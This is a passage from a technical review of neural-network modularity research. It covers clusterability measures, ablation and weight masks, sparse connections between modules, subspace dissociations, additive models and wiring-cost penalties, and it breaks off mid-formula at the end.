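Convolutional networks gave much less consistent results. The researchers trained small ones, with three layers of 64 channels, on the same digits and clothing. Of the 20 networks trained without a weight penalty, three were more clusterable than all their shuffles before pruning, and none were afterwards. On digits, the standard pruned networks had an n-cut of 10.46, worse than the 10.03 of their shuffles. Weight decay had mostly reduced relative clusterability in unpruned fully connected networks, but it had the opposite effect here. All ten networks trained with it were more clusterable than their shuffles before pruning, though none were afterwards.

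A larger VGG network, trained on the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning. Its n-cut was then 6.34, lower than the shuffles' 7.98. With neither dropout nor pruning, its n-cut was 8.19, higher than the shuffles' 3.82.

Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions of itself.

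| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

The n-cut differs far more between architectures than between a trained network and its shuffles. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, and Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture, in which many layers consist of parallel branches. Its shuffles have almost the same n-cut because shuffling leaves the branches in place, so most of its separability was there before training.

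### Two images in one input

The task of adding two unrelated digits shown side by side bears more directly on the central claim. Filan and colleagues squeezed each digit to half its width so that both fit in an ordinary 28×28 image. In a control version, both halves show the same digit and the label is that digit. A network can solve the control task from either half or by combining evidence from both, so processing the halves separately is less useful.

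A separated solution to the sum task would fit easily into these networks, which have 256 units in a hidden layer. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the combining layers could work. If the earlier layers end in ten units for the left digit and ten for the right, and exactly one unit in each set outputs 1, the next layer needs 100 ReLU units, one for each pair of digits. Each has a weight of 1 from each of its two digits and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if both are present. It connects to the output for their sum.

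Filan and colleagues trained five networks on each version and measured them before and after pruning. They also made both versions from pictures of clothing, using the dataset's numerical labels.

| Images | Label | N-cut before pruning (shuffles) | N-cut after pruning (shuffles) | Measurements that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Shared class | 10.04 (10.10) | 8.92 (9.04) | 5 of 10 |
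| Digits | Sum | 9.87 (10.31) | 8.46 (9.18) | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Shared class | 9.78 (9.92) | 8.45 (8.80) | 8 of 10 |
| Clothing | Sum | 9.88 (10.25) | 8.64 (9.05) | 10 of 10 |

Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles for both kinds of image. After pruning, the gap between the digit networks and their shuffles was 0.72 with sums and 0.11 with shared classes. For clothing, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. Training on sums did not consistently improve absolute clusterability, since it lowered the n-cut for digits but raised it for clothing. The clothing networks got only about 72% of the sums right, so they may not have learned the parts of the task well enough to show a clear effect.

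The n-cut of 12 clusters is also not very sensitive to a division into two. As shown above, 12 clusters in a randomly wired network have an n-cut of about 11. If the network instead consisted of two randomly wired halves with no connection between them, each half could hold six clusters with an n-cut of about 5, for a total of about 10. Even complete separation would lower the n-cut by only about 1. The order of the layers complicates this arithmetic, but the result suggests that a gap of 0.72 is not negligible. However, networks that memorised noise had a gap of about 0.4, and the n-cut does not show which units are in which cluster.

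Hod and colleagues clustered networks trained on digit sums and examined the first-layer units in each cluster. For every unit, they correlated its activity before the ReLU with each pixel across the test images. They then averaged the resulting maps within each cluster, after flipping signs so that units with opposite responses would not cancel out. Almost all the clusters correlated more strongly with one half of the image, and the imbalance was greater than in random groups of the same size.

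This is better evidence for the central claim than any n-cut. The two digits are independent, so a first-layer unit with no connections to the right half would have no systematic correlation with it, and the architecture did not mark where one digit ended and the other began. But the result concerns only the first layer, and Hod and colleagues show it in pictures without measuring the weights that cross between the halves. A unit can be connected more strongly to the left half and still have many weak connections to the right. The left and right clusters could also mix in the second layer, long before the network has recognised either digit.

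For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. They did this because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so separate channels for the left and right of an image are unlikely to develop. Networks trained on sums were again somewhat more clusterable than those trained on shared classes, this time in both senses. But only 4 of 20 measurements on the sum task beat all 50 shuffles, all from unpruned networks.

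This version is only a limited test of early separation because the researchers' graph of a convolutional network leaves out the input layer. The graph represents a first-layer filter that responds to only one image and a filter that mixes both as the same kind of node. The search can therefore detect groups of later channels, but not whether each group receives a different image.

Two other tasks gave conflicting results. In one, a network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x²y. The researchers expected it to compute the terms somewhat independently and then combine them. After pruning, the standard networks had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. In the other task, some images showed digits and others showed vertical lines to count. If separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of image,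 the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone, but it was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. However, this task divides the examples rather than the pixels, so it does not test whether a network keeps groups of inputs apart.

### The share of weight inside clusters

Golechha and colleagues use a measure that is easier to interpret. They take a single weight matrix and divide both its inputs and its outputs into k clusters, so that each input cluster has a matching output cluster. The measure is

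C = sum of squared weights inside the clusters / sum of all squared weights.

C is 1 if the matrix is block-diagonal and about 1/k if the k clusters are equally large and unrelated to the weights.

In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, C was about 0.6 for two clusters, where chance is 0.5, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. For clusters of equal size, a C of 0.6 means the typical weight between clusters is √(0.4/0.6), or about 82%, as large as the typical weight within a cluster. Deleting the weights between clusters would remove 40% of the total squared weight, too much to treat as a small error. Grouping units by how the gradients of their weights moved together during training helped a little, but the researchers still call the clusters "highly enmeshed".

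Pythia-70m, a small language model, also had a C of 0.60 for two clusters. Its C was 0.24 for four clusters, slightly below the chance value of 0.25, and 0.12 for eight, again about chance.

Even the 0.6 may be partly a result of the search for clusters. Chance is 1/k only for clusters chosen without looking at the weights. Suppose we fill a 64×64 matrix, the size of one layer in the CIFAR-10 network, with random numbers from a normal distribution. We split the inputs into two arbitrary halves and assign each output to the half that gives it more squared weight. This assignment alone raises C to about 0.57. A comparison with shuffled weights would show how much of the 0.6 comes from training, but Golechha and colleagues compare it only with 1/k.

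The search could also have missed better divisions. The published algorithm clusters the inputs and outputs in separate runs of k-means and has no step to match the two sets of clusters. If they are matched arbitrarily, C will average 1/k even for a perfectly block-diagonal matrix. This could explain why the values for Pythia-70m fall slightly below chance, which is surprising for a search meant to find clusters.

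Low values of C are consistent with the finding that many networks are more clusterable than their shuffles. A network has so many weights that random differences between its shuffles largely average out, so even a small gap between the network and its shuffles can be many standard deviations. For the standard pruned digit classifiers, the shuffles' n-cuts had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so a gap of 0.3 was ten standard deviations. Yet on average 74% of a cluster's edge weight left the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffles. In ResNet-50 the gap was dozens of standard deviations, but the shares were 34.4% and 34.9%. Being more clusterable than the shuffles shows that training has arranged the weights in a pattern, but studying one cluster alone requires most of its weight to stay inside it.

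### What the weights leave out

The n-cut depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, its output becomes ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this, so the network computes the same function. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster and one outgoing weight of 1 to another cluster. Half of its total edge weight connects it to the other cluster. After rescaling, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and only about 1% does. Filan and colleagues standardise the scale of each unit when they train networks to be clusterable, but the measurements above use the trained weights without rescaling.

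The n-cut also counts weights that hardly matter in practice. For example, the pixels at the edge of a handwritten digit image are almost always black, so the weights attached to them rarely affect the network's output, however large they are.

Hod and colleagues point out that a cluster could also be just several copies of one unit, since units with similar weights and activity are likely to end up in the same cluster. They argue that this does not explain all their results, partly because networks trained without weight decay and dropout, which should have fewer copies, often scored higher on their tests of function.

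When Hod and colleagues clustered units by the correlation of their activity on data instead of by their weights, the clusters did about equally well on the same tests. They recommend both methods only for finding groups of units that may be worth studying, since neither identifies what a group does or how the groups work together.

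## Damage tests of what a module does

To find out what a group of units does, researchers damage the network and record which abilities it loses.

Removing everything except a group tests whether the group is sufficient for a task, and removing only the group tests whether it is necessary. Both tests are needed because a group can be sufficient without being necessary if another part of the network can do the same task. The whole network passes both tests for every task, so passing them means little for a large group unless removing the group also leaves performance on other tasks intact.

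### How ablation can mislead

A backup can hide a module's importance, as in the earlier example of two groups that detect the same object. Finding backups can take a huge number of experiments, since a layer of 256 units has 256 possible single ablations, 32,640 ablations of pairs and about 2.8 million of triples.

Sometimes damaging one part of a network activates a backup. Suppose x is 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 otherwise. Unit a copies x, a later unit b computes max(0, x − a), and the network's answer is a + b. In the intact network, b is always 0, so the answer comes entirely from a. Ablating a makes b equal to x, so the answer stays correct. Ablating b alone doesn't change the answer either. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, unless they also notice that b becomes active when a is gone. Retraining a damaged network can also hide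 the damage, because the remaining units can learn to do what the damaged ones did.

Setting a unit to zero can also give later layers a value they never received in training. Suppose a unit in the left module has an activity m that always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and the small variations carry the module's message. Another part of the network does a different task and outputs "yes" if r + m is more than 5.5, where r is 0 or 1. Since m is always close to 5, the output depends only on r. But if we set m to zero, the output is always "no", so the second task seems to need the left module's message when it only needs a number near 5. Setting m to its average of 5 removes the message and leaves the second task intact. Interchange interventions also avoid this problem because they use values the unit takes on real inputs. The combination of values across units may still be new, though.

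Even a double dissociation can miss that two parts contribute to both tasks if one only counts correct answers. Suppose two units each output 1. Task A succeeds if 3 × unit 1 + unit 2 is at least 2, and task B succeeds if unit 1 + 3 × unit 2 is at least 2. Ablating unit 1 lowers A's total from 4 to 1, so A fails, but lowers B's total only from 4 to 3, so B still succeeds. Ablating unit 2 does the reverse. Only the totals show that both units contribute to both tasks.

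### Masks over frozen weights

An early method for finding the part of a network that does a given job removes individual weights instead of whole units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) that a unit can act merely as a wire shared by two computations that use different weights.

They first train a network on a whole task and freeze its weights. Then they choose a sub-task and train a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight gets an adjustable number l, and the mask keeps the weight with probability

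1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ).

This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight. The program repeatedly draws random masks, runs the masked network on the sub-task and adjusts the values of l by gradient descent. A weight that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the program calculates the gradient from a smooth approximation. A penalty proportional to the sum of all l pushes the probabilities down, so a weight tends to stay only if the sub-task needs it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. The mask cannot rescale weights, because that could make the network compute a new function.

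A mask for task A tests whether the weights it keeps are sufficient for A. The inverted mask removes exactly those weights, which tests whether they are necessary. If the inverted mask ruins performance on A but leaves performance on task B intact, those weights are necessary for A but not for B.

In one experiment, networks received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. A random guess at either sum is right 1% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a feedforward network and of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores.

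| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation in networks that nobody designed to be modular. It is stronger in the LSTM, since the damaged feedforward network still got about a fifth of the sums right. The feedforward test was also easier to pass, because the network received one pair of numbers at a time, with the other pair's inputs set to zero, so the two sums could not interfere with each other. The LSTM received both pairs together.

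Csordás and colleagues considered the result a failure, because the network had learned addition twice. They wanted networks to specialise, with different weights for different functions, but also to reuse weights whenever a function recurs. A network that reuses its adder needs less data, because every example trains the same weights. But reuse can conflict with independence. If both sums used one adder, an analyst would have only one part to understand, but damaging it would ruin both sums.

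Another experiment used the same input and output units for addition and multiplication, with an extra input to indicate which operation to perform. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would be only 26% of all the weights used. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% in that case.

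Feedforward networks that kept only the weights for one operation tended to perform that operation even when asked for the other. LSTMs tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that their two operations were more entangled. Across the experiments, weight sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. This is mildly encouraging for the central claim, because the left and right halves of an image arrive at different input units. However, both halves contribute to the same answer, whereas the two sums had separate answers.

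The masks also showed specialisation in image classifiers, where removing certain weights lowered accuracy mainly on one class. In networks that learned to follow text commands, some weights were used only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to the other combinations.

Because the mask is trained, it may select a subnetwork that performs the sub-task in a way the intact network does not. Other researchers have used masks to find subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random, untrained weights. A mask that works is therefore weak evidence of a module unless the inverted mask also has the predicted effect. But Csordás and colleagues point out that the inverted mask can only confirm modules that share no weights.

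### Grouping by causes and by effects

Masks require the researcher to name a sub-task first. Lange and colleagues instead looked for groups of units with similar functions, using four measures of similarity:

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activities vary together across inputs | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | small changes to the same inputs affect both | Upstream |
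| Output sensitivity | small changes in their activity affect the same outputs | Downstream |
| Second derivative of the loss | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other | Downstream |

Upstream measures compare units by what drives them, and downstream measures compare them by what they affect. The researchers used each measure with and without rescaling, giving eight versions. For every hidden layer, they treated the similarities between units as edge weights and searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q.

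Upstream and downstream measures can group the same units differently. Suppose that in a layer of four units, units 1 and 2 receive the left half of an image, and units 3 and 4 receive the right half. Units 1 and 3 feed the first output, and units 2 and 4 feed the second. If the halves are unrelated, upstream measures group the units as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while downstream measures group them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If the similarities within each group are equal, each grouping has a Q of 0.5 under the type of measure that produced it and −0.5 under the other.

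Ablation also measures effects. Removing units 1 and 3 destroys the first output and leaves the second intact, so the downstream groups show a double dissociation. Removing the left module, units 1 and 2, damages both outputs. The layer has perfect early separation, but a researcher who tests only the network's own outputs would conclude that the left and right modules are not specialised. Detecting their specialisation requires a test that depends on one half alone, such as recognising the digit on the left.

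Lange and colleagues found that measures of the same type usually agreed, although upstream and downstream groups had little in common in trained networks. Dropout greatly increased modularity, and other regularisers had smaller effects. The effect of dropout fits the separation that Qian and colleagues produced with it, but a higher Q computed from similarities does not show that units receive separate inputs.

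The measures can also miss similarities, because all four average signed values over the data before discarding the sign. If two units respond to the same pixels in the same way on half the images and in opposite ways on the other half, their input sensitivities can cancel to zero.

Lange and colleagues doubt that strict structural separation is always desirable, because different functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and vice versa.

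### Two modules and a few connections

Béna and Goodman tested how much information two modules can exchange before they stop being specialised. The published study used 25 neurons per module. The first version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used 100 and reported the number of connections at which specialisation appears.

Each module receives an image of one digit, D₀ or D₁. Let P be 0 if both digits are odd or both are even, and 1 otherwise. The correct answer is

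P × D₀ + (1 − P) × D₁.

For the digits 3 and 8, P is 1 and the answer is 3. For 3 and 7, P is 0 and the answer is 7. The researchers left out pairs of equal digits, for which both modules would be right. To keep the two values of P equally common, they also left out pairs in which D₁ follows D₀, such as 3 and 4 or 9 and 0.

Each module is fully connected inside and runs for five time steps. It produces a score for each of the ten digits, and the module with the highest score determines the answer. Sending one bit from the second module to the first is enough to solve the task. The second module can always give its own digit, D₁, a score of 1. The first module needs only the bit for whether D₁ is odd, and can then give D₀ a score of 2 if D₀ is the right answer and 0 otherwise.

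Each module has 10,000 possible connections to the other. The researchers varied the fraction of these that existed, p, from a single connection to all of them. During training, the connections could move to new positions, but their number stayed fixed. Allowing this movement greatly improved the performance of the sparsest networks.

It is hard to measure whether a module recognises its own digit, because the network never had to name that digit every time. One could train a new output layer to read the digit from the module's 100 neurons. But these neurons carry so much information about the image that this works well even if the connections within the module are random. Béna and Goodman therefore used three other measures:

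| Measure | What the researchers compare for the two digits |
|---|---|
| Narrow readout | How accurately a retrained output layer names the digit from only five neurons, through which the module's output must pass |
| Weight mask | What share of the weights in a mask trained to name the digit lies in the module |
| Correlation | How similar the module's activity is on pairs of examples that share the digit |

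Each measure gives one value for the module's own digit and one for the other digit, which they combine into

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other).

A module that is equally accurate on both digits scores 0. The maximum is 1, but a perfectly modular solution would not reach it with the narrow readout. If a module encodes its own digit and whether the other is odd, the excluded pairs leave four possible values for the other digit. The readout can then get that digit right 25% of the time, so the score is (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

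Specialisation measured by the narrow readout and the correlations began to rise only when p was below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 connections in each direction. Q was then above 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. The mask measure began to rise at a higher p, but rose substantially only when p was below about 0.11, or roughly 1,100 connections. The researchers had chosen the mask size, 5% of the weights, so that this measure would show complete separation in the sparsest networks. They conclude that a Q of 0.35 is compatible with little or no specialisation.

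Without any connections between them, each module could only have information about its own digit. By two of the three measures, a hundred connections each way, 1% of those possible, are enough to give the modules information about each other's digits. Training doesn't discourage this, because nothing in the loss penalises passing unnecessary information. Finding only a few cross-connections in a trained network therefore doesn't show that its modules are independent without a check of what those connections carry.

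The threshold may differ for other tasks. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialisation might need such extreme sparsity because the task requires so little communication. They propose varying how much information the modules must exchange.

The published version covers more conditions and replaces the mask measure with an ablation test. The researchers train one readout to identify a digit from both modules together, then remove one module and measure the loss in accuracy. Networks with more connections also solved the main task more accurately, so the connections that reduced specialisation were useful.

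When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, it depended most on module size, and the modules began to specialise when a single module was too small to recognise both digits. Forcing the output through a narrow layer also increased specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest that this is because the output layer can then do less of the processing, so the modules have to do more.

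Specialisation was lower when the two digits were often equal. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, because a readout trained on pairs that are usually equal can often predict the other module's digit without any message from that module. Specialisation was higher when one module received digits and the other received letters. It also changed over the time steps of a single run, depending on when the modules could communicate and how much they could send, so a single score for a module can miss these changes.

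### Modules as directions in activity

The modules in the tests so far were sets of neurons or weights. Saha and colleagues also looked for modules among directions in a layer's joint activity, since separation can depend on the coordinates one uses. They apply a matrix M to the activity h and divide the result into three blocks:

Mh = (part for task A, part for task B, remainder).

At the strictest level, M can only reorder the neurons, so each part is a set of neurons. At the next level, M can rotate the activity. At the most flexible level, M can be any invertible matrix that stays within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

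A small example shows why a rotation may not be enough. Suppose two neurons hold p = u + v and q = v, where task A uses u and task B uses v. Later layers recover u as p − q and v as q. The matrix that turns (p, q) into (p − q, q) separates the two values. If we set p − q to zero, keep q, and convert back, both neurons hold v, so later layers get 0 for u and the correct value for v. If we instead set q to zero and keep p − q, we remove v and leave u intact. No rotation can separate u and v this way, because the two readouts, p − q and q, are not at right angles.

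To find M in recurrent networks, the researchers train it together with two simple readouts. One must produce the correct outputs for task A from A's part alone, and the other must do the same for B. This training aims to make each part sufficient for its task. To test whether each part is also necessary, they run the network on new trials. At every time step, they apply M, set one part to zero, convert back and let the network continue.

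A double-dissociation index summarises the results. It is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, or 0 if the difference is negative. If removing the part for task A lowers accuracy on A by 50 percentage points and on B by 10, and removing the part for task B lowers accuracy on B by 40 points and on A by 5, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Saha and colleagues compared networks whose activation function is tanh with networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The index refers to the same two tasks as before, responding opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

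| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units whose activity varies at least about three times as much in one task | 74% | 30% |
| Index when removing sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Index after rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Index with a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus networks therefore show a clear dissociation even between sets of neurons. This agrees with earlier evidence that units whose activity cannot go below zero tend to develop separate codes. In tanh networks, training an assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08, so the separation in these networks depends on combining neurons.

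A second experiment presented two kinds of evidence at once. Networks with 256 tanh units received noisy signals about motion and colour, and another input told them which one to judge. Neither sets of neurons nor rotations separated the two judgements, but general linear maps did. Average accuracy over ten networks was:

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion part | 51% | 84% |
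| Colour part | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The index calculated from these averages is about 0.28, roughly three quarters of the maximum this test could show. That maximum is about 0.37 because there were only two possible answers, so a network reduced to guessing would still be right half the time. The last row shows that both judgements also rely on the remainder, so the two parts are not self-contained.

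A flexible map might create a dissociation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, the properly trained maps gave an index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The index should also be low for two tasks that require much of the same computation. When the tasks were choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them, it never exceeded about 0.05. These controls are good evidence that the maps find structure already present in the networks.

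The method is not a general search for modules, because the researcher has to choose the two functions in advance and supply the correct answers for each. A network could contain a cleaner division that nobody thought to test. The value of 0.47 is also the best result over several sizes of subspace and limits on stretching. While training each map, the researchers kept the version with the largest selective drops in a preliminary test, so they selected partly for the effect they wanted to measure. The network also performed only one of its 11 tasks on each trial, so the dissociation does not show that it could perform two at once without interference. The motion and colour experiment is closer to the case of two image halves, since both signals arrive together, but the correct answer depends on only one of them at a time.

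The researchers removed subspaces only from the recurrent networks, according to the methods section, although the paper's abstract also describes dissociations under ablation in vision and language models. They tested those other models by retrieval. For vision models, they trained a map to separate an image's content from its artistic style, then checked whether the image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its content or its style. In one image classifier, neighbours shared the image's style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. With maps that only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1. The method worked on most types of vision model but largely failed on ResNets. In language models, a similar test separated grammar from meaning.

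Retrieval shows that a model represents two kinds of information in different directions, but the model may not use those directions. In each of the motion and colour networks, for example, the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal accounted for 77% of the variation, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues propose to test for this in vision models by removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition fails while texture judgements remain accurate.

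## Networks built or trained to be modular, and what reading them gained

Researchers can also force a network to have modules by leaving out connections from the start or penalising them during training. The best test of whether this makes the network easier to understand would be to give people modular and ordinary networks and compare how well they predict, explain or repair them. Most studies measure something easier, such as how many connections remain. Restricting connections can also make the network less accurate, so researchers have to weigh any gain in understanding against the loss of accuracy.

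### One subnetwork for each input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give every input variable its own small neural network. Their models are for tables of data, where each input is a named quantity such as a patient's age. A model with K inputs computes

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

where β is a constant and each f is one of the small networks. For a yes-or-no question, a fixed function then turns the score into a probability. This is the central claim in its simplest form. Each variable group has one member, each interface is a single number, and the combining step only adds.

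Each f takes one number and returns one number, so a graph shows everything it does, and the model needs only one graph per input. Agarwal and colleagues shift each graph so its average over the training data is zero, and adjust β to compensate. The height of a graph then shows how much a value raises or lowers the score. To explain one prediction, a reader looks up one height on each graph and adds them. In a model of credit scores, for example, one applicant scored well partly because of a long credit history, while another lost points for frequent use of credit and a large debt burden.

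The table compares these models with linear or logistic regression, which allows only straight-line effects, and with ordinary networks that can combine inputs freely. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Prediction | Measure | Regression | Additive model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | AUC (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
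| Financial fraud | AUC (higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| Credit score | Error (lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |
| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |

The additive models did about as well as ordinary networks on the first two tasks, but their error was 5% higher when predicting credit scores and 14% higher when predicting house prices.

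Location probably explains part of the loss on house prices. The graph for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the model can only add an effect of longitude to an effect of latitude. Redding, a small city about 300 km north of San Francisco, has almost the same longitude, so the model adds about the same amount for longitude to prices there. The model can lower prices at Redding's latitude to compensate, but this also lowers them everywhere else at that latitude.

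Such a model cannot express the object task. In the version with two pixels on each side, the answer is "yes" if each side has at least one lit pixel. The answer must therefore be "yes" when only the two top pixels or only the two bottom pixels are lit, and "no" when only the two left pixels or only the two right pixels are lit. If each pixel has its own subnetwork, the scores of the two "yes" images add up to the same total as those of the two "no" images, because every pixel is lit once and dark once in each pair. But both "yes" scores have to be above the threshold and both "no" scores below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

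Using one subnetwork for each side instead of each pixel solves the problem, because each subnetwork can detect an object and the sum counts them. The model still cannot compute whether the two sides are equal. An additive model is therefore easy to read only if someone has already found groups of inputs whose effects are roughly additive.

Graphs that describe a model exactly can still describe the world poorly. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary hidden units tended to miss sharp jumps in the data, so they designed a unit that can produce steep slopes more easily. On the intensive-care data, models with this unit had more jagged graphs than models with standard units but were about equally accurate, so a reader cannot use accuracy to decide which graphs to believe. Inputs that rise and fall together cause a similar problem, because the model can assign their shared effect to either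 one. Agarwal and colleagues overlaid the graphs of several trained models so that a reader can see where they differ, and used shading to show where data are plentiful.

They also had a doctor check the model of intensive-care deaths. This comes closer to testing human understanding than an accuracy score does, but one expert's check does not show how much more people learn from these graphs than from another kind of model.

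### Allowing small groups of inputs to interact

Two inputs interact if their joint effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. According to Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, ordinary networks learn interactions but entangle them in hidden layers that serve several interactions at once. They therefore use a regulariser that penalises interaction order, the number of inputs that interact together. A reviewer for the NIPS conference describes it as a penalty on the first layer's weights. That is a natural place for it, because a first-layer unit with connections from only two inputs cannot make a third input interact with them. If the later layers also keep the groups apart until a final sum, the result is an additive model with interactions, for example

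score = β + f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + h(x₄).

The groups can overlap, as those of f and g do here. A model of house prices could use one subnetwork for longitude and latitude together, and a map of that subnetwork's output would show everything it does. The subnetwork could raise the predicted price in San Francisco without raising it in Redding.

Tsang and colleagues report that such models can perform about as well as the best models of the time, and that the user can set the highest interaction order allowed. Even with a low limit, a reader may face many functions, because twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A function of two inputs can be drawn as a map and a function of three as a stack of maps, but functions of more inputs have no simple picture. Recognising a digit depends on many pixels together, so a limit of two or three is unlikely to work for images. Interaction order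 is a reasonable proxy for how hard a model is to read, but it doesn't measure what people understand.

### Making long connections expensive

In both kinds of additive model, the inputs stay apart all the way to the final sum. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, start from an ordinary network and let training decide what to separate and where to combine it. They copy the cost of long connections in brains. Neurons in an artificial network have no location, so the researchers give each one a position. Each layer forms a row, and the rows lie one above another. The training loss then includes an extra term,

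λ × Σ (length of connection × |weight|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all connections. The cost of connections in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks worked in a similar way, but this version suits networks that learn by gradient descent.

In the experiments on formulas, each row was 2 units wide and the rows were 0.1 apart. A connection's length is its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance, so a connection straight up is 0.1 long, and one from the far left of a row to the far right of the next is 2.1 long. The penalty for the same weight is therefore 21 times as large on the longer connection.

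Gradient descent often leaves long connections in place, because moving a neuron's function to a better position would mean weakening its weights and building up the same weights elsewhere, which could raise the loss along the way. The program therefore also swaps neurons. Every 200 training steps, it picks the neurons with the largest total weight in each layer and exchanges each one with the neuron in the same layer whose swap reduces the wiring cost most. The neurons keep their weights, so a swap changes the lengths of connections but not what the network computes. Inputs and outputs can usually be swapped too, which brings related ones together.

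In one test, the network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ as two separate outputs. It divided into two parts with no visible connection, one for x₂ and x₄ and the other for x₁ and x₃. Another test required the network to combine intermediate results. The formula was

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²),

and one of the later layers ended up with a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum under the square root. In this case the penalty produced a very narrow interface that no one had built in.

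The networks became so sparse that Liu and colleagues could write down what they compute. One of them approximates x² as

−1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x),

where σ(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the network's activation function. This gives 0.98 for x = 1 and 0.83 for x = −1, where the exact answer is 1. Anyone can check such a formula by hand, so this is a real gain in understanding. However, the researchers knew the target formula and did not test whether other people could have worked it out from the network.

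The penalty raised the error on all three formula tasks, by about a quarter on one and by factors of about 8 and 11 on the other two, although the errors remained small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Clearly separated parts can still depend on one another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. The network developed three parallel modules and answered every case correctly. Removing one module reduced accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. They compare this to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the remaining two would still give the right answer. More likely, each module gives partial evidence about every possible answer, and only the total reliably favours the right one. Studying one module would then show what evidence it contributes,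 but that would not be enough to predict the network's answer.

The arrangement of modules also depends on chance. Changing the initial weights by about one part in a million altered the final wiring, and other random starting points produced different numbers of modules. Someone who has understood one trained network may therefore have to analyze the next one from scratch.

### Modules that control movement

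Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used distance penalties in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions that lead to rewards. Their networks played three small games. In the first, the player had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The third was a three-dimensional version of the second. The network received the positions of objects relative to the player and scored each possible step.

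They replaced the penalty on a weight's size with its logarithm,

log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1),

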